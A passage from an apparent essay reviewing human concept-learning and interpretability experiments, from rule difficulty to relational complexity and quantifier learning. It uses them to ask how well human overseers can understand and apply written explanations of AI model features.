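- "Medium or large", the same as "not small", came 20th.
- "Small or large", the same as "not medium", came 43rd.

Each of these is a single negation and has the same chance accuracy, so a person who translated them all into negations should find them about equally easy. The last one differs because small and large are not adjacent sizes, whereas small and medium form a range that a person can think of as one thing. Perhaps an "or" is easy when its alternatives form a single group and hard when they don't.

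If that carries over to text, the number of disjuncts will be a poor measure of how difficult some explanations are. "French or Italian text" should be easier to work with than "French text or legal text", although each has two disjuncts. Explanations of polysemantic features will usually be of the harder kind. The experiment used only three colours, so a choice of two could be shortened to "not" the third. There are far more than three languages, so "French or Italian" can't be shortened this way, and the wudsy data don't include a case like that.

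### Negation and exclusive or

People have little trouble learning rules that negate a single property. "Not circle" ranked 9th, and "circle and not blue" ranked 7th in one version and 18th in the other. This suggests that people can also understand explanations with one exception, such as "starts with S, except 'short'", which have the same form as "circle and not blue".

A negation that covers a whole rule is harder. "Circle and blue" came 15th and "not both" came 28th, although they divide the objects in the same way and differ only in which group is wudsy. "Neither circle nor blue" likewise did worse than "circle or blue", even though it applies to the smaller group (12 objects against 15), which was an advantage in Feldman's experiment. The objects in that group have no colour or shape in common. All they share is that they are not circles and not blue.

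Exclusive or is harder still. Four of the rules in the table have a chance accuracy of 51%, so their rankings are easier to compare. From easiest to hardest, they are "circle or blue", "neither", exclusive or, and its opposite, "both or neither". This order roughly fits Feldman's law, since the first two rules have two literals and the last two have four.

McGlynn's *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment as a Function of Memory* had groups solve such problems together, and they also had the most trouble with these two forms. The order, from easiest to hardest, was "both", "neither", "one without the other", "both or neither" and exclusive or. "Neither" was easier than "one without the other" in this study, the reverse of the wudsy result, so the order of the easier forms probably depends on the task.

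### Relational rules

The hardest concept to learn was "exactly one object is blue". "The only blue object" looks just as simple and almost the same in plain English, but it ranked 42nd from easiest. It picks out one object, whereas "exactly one object is blue" is a condition on the whole set. If exactly one object is blue, every object in the set is wudsy, including the green and yellow ones, and otherwise none is. A similar rule, which makes everything wudsy if the set contains a triangle and nothing wudsy otherwise, was also in the hardest third.

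Piantadosi and colleagues think there may be some concepts in this third that no participant learned, though they don't list them. "Shares a feature with every object" and "there is another object of the same shape, which has the same colour as a further one" ranked just above last place, so they are likely candidates, but a low average doesn't prove that nobody learned them. A few people did reach high accuracy on "exactly one object is blue".

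Relational rules with the same form can differ a good deal in difficulty. Ranked from easiest to hardest, "there is another object of the same colour" came 56th, the shape version 59th and the size version 84th, though any count of literals or symbols would give all three the same length. "Same size as a circle" was also in the hardest third, while "same shape as a blue object" was in the middle third. The fitted models also indicate that people compare colours and shapes more readily than sizes.

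Some relational rules look easier than they are because few objects fit them. One rule in the easiest third seems to mean "a blue circle that is alone in its set", and Piantadosi and colleagues cite it as one that people learned fast. On average, only five of the 25 sets contain a single object, and one in nine of those objects is a blue circle, so a typical run would include one object that fits the rule or none. Someone who always answered "no" would be right about 99% of the time without understanding the rule. Overseers face the same problem with rarely active features, because a reader can score well by predicting "inactive" nearly every time without having learned anything.

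People also mistake a similar rule for the correct one. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) models the wudsy data with a learner that states its guesses in English. When the rule was "the largest object, if it is also blue", both the model and the participants seem to have learned "the largest blue object" instead. The two rules agree on many sets, but they differ on a set with a large green circle and a small blue triangle, where the triangle is the largest blue object but not the largest object. A person who has learned the wrong rule will confidently misclassify the triangle.

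### All or nothing

The 78% average combines participants who learned a concept with others who never did. On many concepts, a participant made mistakes for a while, then seemed to understand the concept and answered almost perfectly from then on. For "circle or blue", two participants were still making mistakes at the end. For "not one of the largest or smallest", most people kept making the same mistakes on the same objects, while three found the rule early and made almost no errors after that.

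People work out the rule at different moments, so average accuracy rises smoothly even when hardly anyone improves smoothly. *Component learning* (1964) describes the same pattern in earlier experiments with two categories. Researchers aligned the participants' records at the moment each person solved the problem, instead of at the start. Before that moment, accuracy was flat at 50%, with no sign of partial knowledge.

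As with Type II, the average score may not match any individual's score. For example, if 4 of 20 people score 100% and the other 16 score 60%, the average is 68%. A test of feature explanations should report how many readers can apply an explanation as well as the average score, because an explanation that everyone half understands could have the same average as one that only a few people fully understand.

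### "Tallest"

Participants had to write down what they thought "wudsy" meant at three points in the experiment, but Piantadosi and colleagues found these descriptions too ambiguous to analyse. For example, people wrote "tallest" both for a concept in which a wudsy object had to be taller than all the others and for one in which objects that tied for tallest were wudsy too.

The two rules differ only when objects tie for the largest size. One rule then makes all the tied objects wudsy, and the other makes none of them wudsy. Ties are common with three sizes, and about 38% of random sets like the ones used here have a tie for the largest. Two people who both describe the rule as "tallest" could therefore disagree about more than a third of the sets.

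A short feature explanation can leave the same kind of choice unstated. For example, "the most recent name in the text" doesn't specify what happens when a sentence ends with two names joined by "and". The short version is easier to read partly because it omits this case, which makes the feature seem simpler than it is. An overseer would notice the omission only when they came across such a sentence.

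Piantadosi and colleagues took the ambiguity as some evidence that people did not represent the rules mentally as English phrases. Brain research also supports this view. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) scanned people while they worked out rules that turn one list of numbers into another. The brain areas that process language showed little or no response. Two people with severe aphasia, who had lost most of their ability to understand sentences, could still do the reasoning tasks. So a person may know a rule exactly but write it down loosely, or read a loose phrase and form an exact rule that the writer didn't intend.

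Language models can also label objects well but describe the rule badly. Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4, the model that explained neurons in OpenAI's pipeline, to label the wudsy objects and state its rule. On Boolean rules, it got 93% of the labels late in the task right, the same as people, but its final stated rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44% of these rules. For relational rules, none of its final answers were equivalent. It tended to combine properties. For "the only blue object", it gave "small blue rectangle or triangle", which matched 82% of the labels it had seen.

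GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may do better. But if the models that explain features have this tendency to any degree, they could give the overseer a long, only roughly correct list of properties for a feature that has a short relational explanation.

### Which logical words do people think with?

Piantadosi and colleagues designed their experiment to find the logical operators from which people build rules. For each candidate collection of operators, they fitted a Bayesian learner that prefers short formulas to people's answers on one series of sets, then tested how well it predicted answers on another.

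| Model, fitted to Boolean concepts only | Variance in answers explained |
|---|---|
| And, or, not, "if … then", "both or neither" | 88% |
| And, or, not | 87% |
| NAND only | 84% |
| The five operators of the first row, with no preference for short formulas | 77% |
| Similarity to remembered examples, no rules | 55% |

There is strong evidence that people use rules and prefer short ones, but weaker evidence about which operators those rules contain. On the main measure of fit, the richest language scored highest, but it was reliably better only than NAND alone, not than plain "and, or, not". The plain language was somewhat better at predicting how hard each concept was on average. So it remains open whether exclusive or should count as one step or several.

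The model fits don't show what causes the "and"/"or" asymmetry either. A model fitted to all 108 concepts gave "and" a higher starting probability than "or", as if people expected "and" rules, but the model fitted to the Boolean concepts alone did not.

For the full set of concepts, the best language added three operators ("there is", "for all" and "there is at most one") and explained 66% of the variance, compared with 58% for the best Boolean language from the table. Adding operators that range over properties, as in "there is some colour that all the objects have", made the predictions worse.

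A fitted language can only contain what researchers thought of including. Ellis gave 16 new participants the rule "objects with the majority colour", which the relational language can't express with its 28 primitives. They learned it after a few sets. "Majority" is an everyday idea with its own word, but the researchers happened not to include it as a primitive.

Later models do better by relying less on a fixed list. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) trained a small neural network to imitate the best rule model on 200,000 simulated learning problems, then trained it further on participants' real answers. They measured success by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the answers people then gave, so scores closer to zero are better.

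| Model | Log-likelihood on new answers |
|---|---|
| Best of the 21 original rule models | −79,023 |
| Network that only imitates a rule model | −77,250 |
| Network trained only on people's answers | −106,926 |
| Hybrid, with both kinds of training | −69,424 |

Most of these new answers were about concepts that had also appeared in training, which makes the test easier. But training on people's answers also improved predictions for 11 concepts not included in that training.

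Learning from people mostly made the hybrid favor simpler rules. The rules that best described its answers had, on average, 2.2 fewer operations than those that best described the imitation alone. Loo and colleagues had raised the opposite possibility, that people add extra properties as GPT-4 does and have no strong preference for short rules. The result of Lake and colleagues should carry more weight because it comes from people's own answers, while Loo and colleagues based their conjecture on GPT-4's descriptions.

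People also missed particular parts of rules. When the rule was "the only blue or green object in the set", some people learned the colours but missed "only", so they were still tempted to mark blue or green objects in sets that contained several of them.

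## How many related things can a reader keep in mind at once?

Several relational rules in the wudsy experiment were short but still hard to learn, so length can't fully explain the difficulty. A relational explanation of a feature might be "active on a name that already appeared as the subject of an earlier clause". In the sentence "Mary thanked John before John phoned Mary", this feature would be active on the second "Mary" but not on the second "John", because John was the object of the first clause. Both are repeated names in the second clause, so a reader who turns the explanation into a list of such properties will wrongly expect the feature to be active on "John" too.

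To understand how things are related, a reader has to attach each name to the role it plays, which psychologists call binding. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) gives an example in which John loves Mary and Tom loves Wendy. Someone who remembers only that John and Tom love someone and that Mary and Wendy are loved can't tell whether John loves Mary or Wendy.

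Bindings also seem to be the first thing people lose. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people remember lists of words and tested them on one word at a time. They made more errors on longer lists, but the wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list and very rarely words that weren't on it. Longer lists therefore damaged memory for the bindings but not for the words. If explanations work the same way, an overseer struggling with one will remember the things it mentions but mix up their roles.

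### Relational complexity

Halford and colleagues measure this kind of difficulty by relational complexity, the number of variables a person must consider jointly in the hardest step of a task. Their example is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money you have, there are two variables, money and restaurant. The occasion adds a third, because an important one might justify a more expensive place, but mainly for people with plenty of money. Hunger adds a fourth, because it might make people extravagant unless they are really poor.

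The variables in this example interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the values of the others. If they didn't, a person could think about money first and the occasion afterwards, without having to keep all the variables in mind at once.

A long rule can therefore have low relational complexity. The rule "active on January, February, March", and so on through December, has twelve literals, but the reader only has to compare the word with one month at a time. Halford and colleagues make the same point about counting peas in a box, which takes many steps but little effort at each.

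A short rule can have high relational complexity. One example is "active when the first number is to the second as the third is to the fourth". A feature that follows this rule would be active on 2, 4, 3, 6 but not on 2, 4, 3, 7. The reader can't tell whether the last number fits without considering the other three, so Halford and colleagues give proportions a complexity of four.

### From two variables to five

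Halford later tested the limit with Baker, McCredden and Bain, in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They asked people to interpret statistical interactions because that task can't easily be broken into smaller parts. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this kind of data.

Each problem paired a bar graph of invented data on an everyday topic with a description that the participant had to complete. In a two-way problem, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, with a stronger preference for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. A three-way problem could add that this increase in preference from chocolate to carrot is greater for iced cakes than for plain ones. The problems had up to five variables, each with two values.

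More variables normally mean more bars and more text, which could themselves make a problem harder. The researchers therefore compared one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions, since both need eight bars, and kept the amount of text about equal. They did the same with one four-way interaction and a pair of three-way ones.

Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way ones. Their confidence fell too. According to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press summary of the study, they made comments such as "I kept losing information" after the four-way and five-way problems.

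The 2005 researchers concluded that the limit is about four variables, but they counted variables differently from the 1998 paper. That paper counts the outcome as a variable, so a three-way interaction involves four. The 2005 figure excludes the outcome, perhaps because the descriptions encouraged people to treat "prefers fresh to frozen" as one unit. An overseer should probably not rely on the 2005 figure, because the participants were trained for the task and their performance had already declined at four variables.

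An experiment with thirty people doing one kind of problem can't establish a single limit for all reading. The graphs showed invented preferences, which are unfamiliar, and people who know a subject well may be able to keep more in mind. But the experiment suggests that expertise in reading data doesn't remove the limit, which matters because the people who check feature explanations will often have that expertise.

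### Four or seven?

The best-known estimate of how much people can hold in mind at once is George Miller's, from 1956, of about seven chunks. A chunk is a group of elements that a person handles as one unit, so "cat" is one chunk for a reader of English and three for someone who knows only the letters. Later estimates were mostly lower. Halford and colleagues recount that Broadbent suggested in 1975 that Miller's seven might come from two systems combined, each holding three or four items, and that Fisher's 1984 study of visual scanning found a typical value of four.

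Nelson Cowan also argued for about four in 2001, and *The Magical Mystery Four*, a later article, puts the capacity of young adults' central memory store at 3 to 5 meaningful items. The question is still open. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) ran five experiments to compare Cowan's four-unit model with a seven-unit model, and they ask in their subtitle whether the answer depends on what you are counting.

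These estimates concern how much a person can store, whereas relational complexity is about how much a person can use in one decision. Halford and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of adding 79 and 86 in your head. Adding 9 and 6 is processing, because both numbers determine the answer, while remembering that result as you work on the tens is storage.

An overseer with a written explanation on the screen doesn't need to remember much of it. Miller's and Cowan's limits matter more when the overseer has to remember the explanation while searching a page of text for the earlier clauses. The limit on processing applies even when everything is in view, as it did for the participants who had the graph and the description in front of them.

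The two estimates of four are not fully independent. Halford and colleagues argued in 1998 that each variable in a relation behaves like a chunk, and they partly derived their limit from the memory studies. Their direct evidence at the time was a survey in which they asked 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way.

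Relational complexity also doesn't account for all the mental effort. *Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* points out that facts a person must keep in mind for later add to the load even when they are unrelated. So an explanation with fewer than four variables could still be tiring to use.

### Counting things and counting properties

Some rules about several things at once are surprisingly easy, partly because people can count. *Quantification and the language of thought* (Kemp, 2009) compared two sets of eight cards. In one set, each card showed a single square that could have a border, dots and a slash. In the other, each card showed three squares, and each square either had its own marking or was plain. Every card in both sets can be described by three yes-or-no facts, so Boolean complexity predicts the same difficulty for both.

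Kemp proposed that people think readily with quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some") when they range over objects, and less readily when they range over the properties of one object. "At least two of the squares have a marking" can be expressed compactly as "for every square, there is a different square with a marking", which contains two basic statements ("a different square" and "with a marking"). To say that a single square has at least two markings, a person who can't quantify over properties has to spell out the possible combinations of markings.

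| Rule | Length for one square with three properties | Length for three squares with one marking each |
|---|---|---|
| At least two are present | 5 | 2 |
| Exactly one is present, or all three | 10 | 4 |

These are Shepard's Types IV and VI again, and the second is parity, normally the hardest of the six.

Twenty adults each used one set of cards to learn all ten categories that contain four of the eight cards. They could move the cards around on the screen while coloured borders showed which ones belonged. When they felt ready, they sorted the cards from memory, without the borders. If they made a mistake, they went back to learning. On average, the ten categories took them a total of 557 seconds with the single squares and 467 seconds with the three squares.

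The two rules in the table differed most between the groups, and both took a smaller share of the learning time with three squares. Kemp states the opposite in one sentence of the results, but this seems to be a slip, since Kemp presents the finding as support for the prediction. The lengths in Kemp's language correlated with learning times at 0.84 for the single squares and 0.83 for the three squares. For each rival language, the correlation dropped to about 0.27 on at least one of the sets.

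People's written descriptions fit this account. In the three-square group, 18 of the 20 descriptions of these two rules mentioned a quantity or a count, compared with 3 of 20 in the single-square group. Each group had only about ten people, so the exact times don't mean much, but the difference in the descriptions is large.

If the result carries over to text, "active in sentences with at least two foreign names" should be easier to use than "active on words with at least two of these properties: foreign, capitalised, plural", because the reader has to count names rather than properties of a single word.

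Kemp (2012), in *Exploring the conceptual universe*, extended the approach to domains, including kinship, that are built from any combination of objects, features and relations. Parab (2026), in *Towards a universal language of concepts*, says the learner in Kemp's work searches for the shortest description of a category in a language that includes "for all" and "there exists".

The 2009 paper mentions studies in which people learned categories defined by whether a relation held between each pair of three people. The parity category, in which exactly one pair or all three pairs have the relation, was easier than Types III, IV and V, which reverses the usual order. Social psychologists took this as evidence of a special way of thinking about social life, since two friends with a common enemy form a familiar pattern. Kemp thinks a short description in a general language explains the result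 equally well.

### "At least three" and "an even number"

Explanations that count things also differ in difficulty. Linguists call a quantifier upward monotone if a true statement that uses it stays true when the count rises, as with "at least 4 of the squares are red". A quantifier is downward monotone if the statement stays true when the count falls, as with "at most 3". "At least 6 or at most 2" is neither, because it is true for 2 red squares, false for 3 and true again for 6.

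Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe experiments from 2019 in which neural networks learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2". These results are not direct evidence about people. Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik (2026) tested people, but on other quantifiers, in *Adult learning of a novel quantifier tracks semantic universals*. Their 372 participants read sentences such as "Gleeb of the squares are red" above a row of shapes, judged whether each sentence was true, and got feedback. Each person learned one meaning of "gleeb" over 84 trials, then answered 12 more without feedback.

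| Meaning of "gleeb" | Accuracy in the test | People with at least 10 of 12 right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 81% | 51% |
| The last 3 | 70% | 23% |
| The first 3 | 70% | 24% |
| At most 2 | 67% | 30% |
| Between 3 and 6 | 67% | 22% |
| Not all | 67% | 43% |
| An even number | 58% | 22% |
| Not only | 53% | 4% |

"At least 3" was reliably easier to learn than "at most 2", "between 3 and 6" and "an even number", but those three didn't differ reliably from one another. The experiment therefore supports an advantage for "at least" but not for monotone quantifiers in general. It didn't test rules with a single gap, such as "at least 6 or at most 2". The closest human result comes from an earlier experiment by Chemla, Buccola and Dautriche, in which people learned rules such as "there are 1, 2 or 4 red circles" more slowly than monotone ones.

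Familiar words may explain part of the advantage. Someone who thinks "gleeb" means "some" or "most" will often answer correctly when it means "at least 3", without having learned that meaning. Ramotowska and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and had chosen displays that varied in how well such words would fit.

Relational complexity may help explain the results for "the first 3", which makes people relate colour to position, and for "not only". "Not only squares are red" is true when some other shape is red, so people had to look at shapes the sentence didn't mention, and only 4% reached 10 out of 12. Relational complexity doesn't explain why "an even number" was harder than "at least 3", because in both cases a person can count the red squares first and then judge the number.

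An overseer who reads "active after an even number of quotation marks" only has to count, because the explanation already states the rule. These results are therefore more relevant to noticing that an explanation is wrong than to understanding it. For example, a person who expects a feature to be active after at least a certain number of quotation marks may be slow to notice that the number has to be even.

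### Splitting and grouping

People deal with complicated things every day, mostly without noticing a limit of four variables. Halford and colleagues agree, and say people can get around the limit by splitting a task into steps or grouping several variables into one.

Splitting works for the explanation about names, because the reader can first list the subjects of the earlier clauses and then check whether the current name is on the list. It also works for the proportion, if the reader knows to divide the second number by the first and the fourth by the third, and then compare the results. Splitting also helped young children in an experiment by Andrews and Halford. Told that red goes above green and green above blue, the children found it easier to build the tower than to predict whether red or blue would be higher. They could build using one fact at a time, but to predict they had to combine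 both facts in a single decision. When the researchers equalised the number of facts per decision, the difference between building and predicting was no longer significant.

Finding the steps to solve a problem can be harder than carrying them out. Halford and colleagues borrow a puzzle from Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Counting back five days from Friday shows that the day before yesterday was Sunday, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Each step is easy, but to plan them you have to work out how all the days relate before solving any part. An explanation that gives the steps in order could remove that work.

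Some relations lose information when split, and Halford and colleagues have a test for this. Suppose John played tennis at the school and football at the park, and Mark played football at the park. If you split this into a list of who played which game and a list of which game was played where, you can recover the original facts. But if Mark also played football at the school, the two lists would allow John to have played football there too, which is false. Splitting by person or by place also allows false combinations, so the reader has to consider person, game and place together.

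A feature could behave like this too. It might be active on formal English and informal French in legal texts, but on informal English and formal French in texts about sport. A reader who knows only two of the three properties can't tell whether the feature is active. It is active when an odd number of the properties "formal", "English" and "legal" hold, so a reader could count them, but Kemp's participants seldom counted the properties of a single object.

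The reader could instead look up one row at a time in a table of all eight combinations of the three yes-or-no properties. This keeps the relational complexity of each step low, but the number of rows doubles with each additional property. Four interacting properties need 16 rows, and ten need 1,024.

Grouping has a different drawback, which is that it hides how the parts are related. Speed is distance divided by time, a relation between three variables, but a driver can read it as one number on a dial. To work out how speed would change if the distance grew and the time shrank, the driver has to go back to the three variables. Grouping also takes practice, and a name often helps. "Sarcastic", for example, groups what someone says, what they mean and how the two differ. A reader can apply the word without thinking about its parts, but may have trouble predicting near misses, where only one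 part changes.

People who can neither split a problem nor group its parts tend to solve an easier problem instead. According to a 2005 University of Queensland news release about the interaction experiment, an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. Halford and colleagues compare this to analysing a three-way experiment two variables at a time, which gives mostly correct conclusions but misses the three-way interaction.

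Participants did something similar in an earlier wudsy experiment with 381 people. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2010), in *Beyond Boolean logic*, found that "the unique largest blue object" was easier to learn than "same shape as the unique largest blue object", which requires people to keep track of one more object, the one they are comparing with the largest blue one. In the second half of the experiment, when the correct rule was "same shape as the unique largest blue object" and the simpler "same shape as the largest object" gave a different answer, only 52% of participants followed the correct rule more than half the time.

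The rule "one of the largest objects" had a simpler alternative, "objects of the maximum size", which doesn't require comparing an object with the rest of its set. The two rules disagree when a set contains no object of the maximum size, and in those cases only 36% of participants mostly followed the relational rule. An overseer who simplified an explanation in this way could still be right about most texts.

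## Is a rule easier to use when one is told it than when one must discover it?

The main objection to applying these results to feature explanations is that an overseer gets the rule in writing, while most participants had to discover it. Much of what makes a rule hard to learn may not make it hard to use, because a reader doesn't have to think of the right rule or keep track of which others the examples have ruled out.

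A rule could be much easier to use when one is told it than when one must discover it. The hardest wudsy concept to learn is "exactly one object is blue", but anyone who reads that rule can count the blue objects in a set and say which objects are wudsy.

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people can use a rule that they could not discover themselves. Participants could not learn a certain relational concept from examples, but they applied it correctly when given a definition that a machine-learning program had produced. Muggleton and colleagues concluded that some relational concepts are hard for people to find but easy to understand once stated.

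They measured understanding as a school reading test does, by asking questions after a short period of study. In one of their examples, the text defines p1 as "father or mother" and p as p1 applied twice. Given that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, the reader must decide whether p holds between John and Harry. It does, because p means "grandparent". The definition contains an "or" and relates three people, but a reader can work through it one step at a time.

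So the objection is at least partly right. But a written rule can still be too complicated to use, and we may still be able to tell from the learning experiments which rules those are.

### Applying a rule one already knows

*Response times seen as decompression times in Boolean concept use* (Bradmetz and Mathy, 2008) measured how long people take to apply a rule they have already learned. In three experiments, 65, 49 and 84 undergraduates learned concepts involving two or three properties and then classified objects. Bradmetz and Mathy describe learning as compressing examples into a rule and classifying as decompressing it. In their model, a rule that takes longer to learn also takes longer to apply. The response times supported the model, especially a version in which people process information serially and in a fixed order. That version also fitted better than a model in which people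 compare each object with remembered examples.

A simplified calculation shows why the two times might be linked. Suppose a person checks an object's properties one at a time, always in the same order, and stops as soon as the answer is certain. For "black objects", one check is enough. For "at least two of black, square and large", the person can stop after two checks if the object is a black square or a white triangle. The other half of the objects need a third check, so the average is 2.5. Here are the averages for Shepard's six types, using the best order for each. In the last column, the person can choose the next property after seeing the previous one.

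| Type | Checks in a fixed order | Checks in a flexible order |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 |
| II | 2 | 2 |
| III | 2.5 | 2 |
| IV | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| V | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| VI | 3 | 3 |

The fixed-order column matches the classic order of learning difficulty, including the tie between Types III, IV and V. This model is much cruder than the one Bradmetz and Mathy tested, and their participants had discovered the rules themselves. But it gives a reason to expect that rules that are hard to learn will also be slow to apply, even for someone who knows them perfectly.

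The same calculation predicts no difference between "and" and "or". If half the objects are circles and half are blue, "circle and blue" and "circle or blue" both take 1.5 checks on average, while "circle exclusive-or blue" takes two.

### Meals and medicines for aliens

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, gave people the rules and left them on the screen. The rules formed a decision set, which is a list of independent "if … then" statements. Participants read that a machine-learning system had inferred what each of several aliens likes to eat in various situations or, in a second version, which medicines suit each alien's symptoms. Because the aliens were fictional, participants couldn't use prior knowledge and had to rely on the rules. A dictionary on the same screen listed which foods were grains, which drugs were antibiotics, and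 so on.

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study by much the same team, gives an example. One line of the rules defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing". The alien is coughing and it is the weekend, so the reader has to conclude that "windy" applies, then find the line for windy weekends, which recommends fruit and grains.

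Lage and colleagues varied the complexity of the rules in three ways, each in a separate experiment:

- **Size.** The decision set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and the "then" part of each line had 2 or 5 terms.
- **Intermediate concepts.** There were 1, 3 or 5 concepts like "windy". Some decision sets named and defined them on lines of their own, and others wrote them out in full wherever they were needed.
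- **Repetition.** The conditions that applied to the alien appeared between 2 and 5 times in the rules.

Every participant did three tasks. In the simulation task, they used the rules to choose a recommendation. In the verification task, they judged whether a given recommendation was correct. In the counterfactual task, they saw a recommendation and a change to one of the facts, such as "anxious" in place of "hoarse", and judged whether the change would affect the recommendation's correctness.

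The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each version of each experiment, and told them to put accuracy first and speed second. They kept 367 for the analysis. The table shows how many seconds each kind of complexity added to the response time for correct answers. It includes results from the earlier study, which used only the verification task, for comparison.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues, food | Same study, medicine | Lage and colleagues, food | Same study, medicine |
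|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each "then" part | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

In the 2019 study, each new concept added about six seconds and each new line only about one. The effect of concepts was reliable in both versions. After correction for the number of tests, the effects of lines and terms were reliable only in the medicine version. The paper's text attributes these two effects to the food version, but its results table contradicts this. Repetition had no reliable effect on time in either version.

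The difference between six seconds and one probably arose because readers needed every concept to reach the answer but could skim past lines that didn't apply. A feature explanation that lists the twelve months would be like the extra lines. An explanation that defines "formal" and then defines "legal" in terms of "formal" would be more like the extra concepts. Counting words or literals would miss this difference.

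People were also faster when the concepts had no names. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that readers may prefer finding the answer in one long line to putting it together from two short ones. However, each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, so readers had little chance to benefit from learning it.

None of these kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The largest decision sets had ten lines with five terms in each "then" part, or 50 terms not counting the conditions. The accurate formula for the imaginary "starts with S" feature, with its 50 exceptions, is about as long. With the formula on the page, checking one word against those exceptions might be slow but not especially difficult.

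The type of task did affect accuracy. In the size experiments, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a quarter of the odds for a simulation question in the medicine version, and about a fifth in the food version. Someone who got 90% of the simulation questions right would therefore get about 60% to 70% of the counterfactual questions right. Guessing would get half of them right, because "yes" and "no" were equally common answers.

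This may be the study's most worrying result for an overseer. Of the three tasks, the counterfactual one is closest to naming near misses, because both require the reader to work out what happens when one detail changes. Someone could use an explanation well to classify texts and still have trouble finding the feature's boundary.

### The missing participants

The accuracy result depends on the 367 people in the analysis, only 41% of those recruited. Before the experiment, participants answered three practice questions, one for each task, and anyone who made a mistake got a second set of three. Lage and colleagues dropped everyone who made a mistake in both sets, as well as six people who took more than five minutes over a single question.

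They had good reasons. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer report on the same experiments, they write that a substantial proportion of participants were rushing to get paid. In the shorter paper, they also point out that real users of such a system would normally have some training, which an online experiment can't provide.

But the practice questions tested the same ability as the experiment, so leaving out people who failed them raises the average accuracy, as the researchers acknowledge. It may also hide the effect of complexity, because the people most likely to go wrong on ten lines are probably also the ones who failed the practice questions. Nobody can tell from the published results how many of the 533 missing participants were careless and how many were trying but couldn't follow the rules.

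The earlier study, by Narayanan and colleagues, was less selective, keeping 452 of 600 people (75%) after practice questions that covered only verification. Accuracy fell as the decision sets got longer, and the fall was statistically reliable in the medicine version. If the published figure is a change in the proportion of correct answers, as its size suggests, accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points when the sets went from 2 lines to 10. But accuracy was higher when there were more intermediate concepts, and this effect was also reliable in the medicine version. The researchers suggest that some kinds of complexity make people slow down and think more carefully.

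The two studies also used different tasks and questions, so the stricter selection may not be the reason the effect of length disappeared. Complexity may have affected accuracy even in the 2019 study. In the medicine version, extra terms in the "then" part appeared to lower accuracy, but the result (p = 0.011) was not significant after correction for the number of tests. If this estimate is correct, going from two terms to five would reduce a reader's accuracy from 90% to about 86%.

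People who are already good at using rules of this kind seem mostly to slow down as the rules get longer, at least up to ten lines. That may be enough for a company that can select and train its overseers, but it doesn't show that people in general can understand a ten-line explanation.

### A formula with two terms or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied a rule in which every part counts, unlike a decision set, where a reader can ignore most of the lines. The model estimated the price of New York apartments by adding up amounts for different properties, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The first of the four experiments had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model that used two properties and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see the formula, and half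 could see only the model's predictions. Another group had no model.

Before the test, everyone who was given a model saw ten apartments with the model's predictions. They then guessed what it would predict for new apartments. People who couldn't see the formula could work out something about it from the ten examples, so the experiment also compares being told a rule with having to discover it.

People who could see the two-term formula guessed most accurately, while those who could see the eight-term formula guessed least accurately, worse on average than people who saw no formula. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned the analysis that singled out the eight-term formula, so that finding deserves some caution despite the replication.

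The eight-term formula isn't complicated in Halford's sense, because its terms don't interact. But probably few participants did eight multiplications in their heads for each of a dozen apartments, and a formula can't help people much if they don't carry it out. A feature explanation that lists weighted clues, such as "somewhat more active on legal terms, slightly less on questions", could fail in the same way, because the reader would have to combine all the clues to make one prediction.

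The experiments also tested whether people noticed when the model was wrong. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. Participants saw this estimate before giving their own. In each of the first two experiments, those who could see the formula stayed closer to the bad estimate than those who couldn't.

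People who saw the formula had just guessed that the model would predict a higher price for this apartment, and they may have stuck to that guess. Or the formula may have distracted them from the apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and the difference disappeared. The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-term model, didn't ask people to guess the model's prediction. People who saw the formula still did worse, so sticking to an earlier guess can't be the whole explanation. But when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference, which fits the idea that the formula distracted people.

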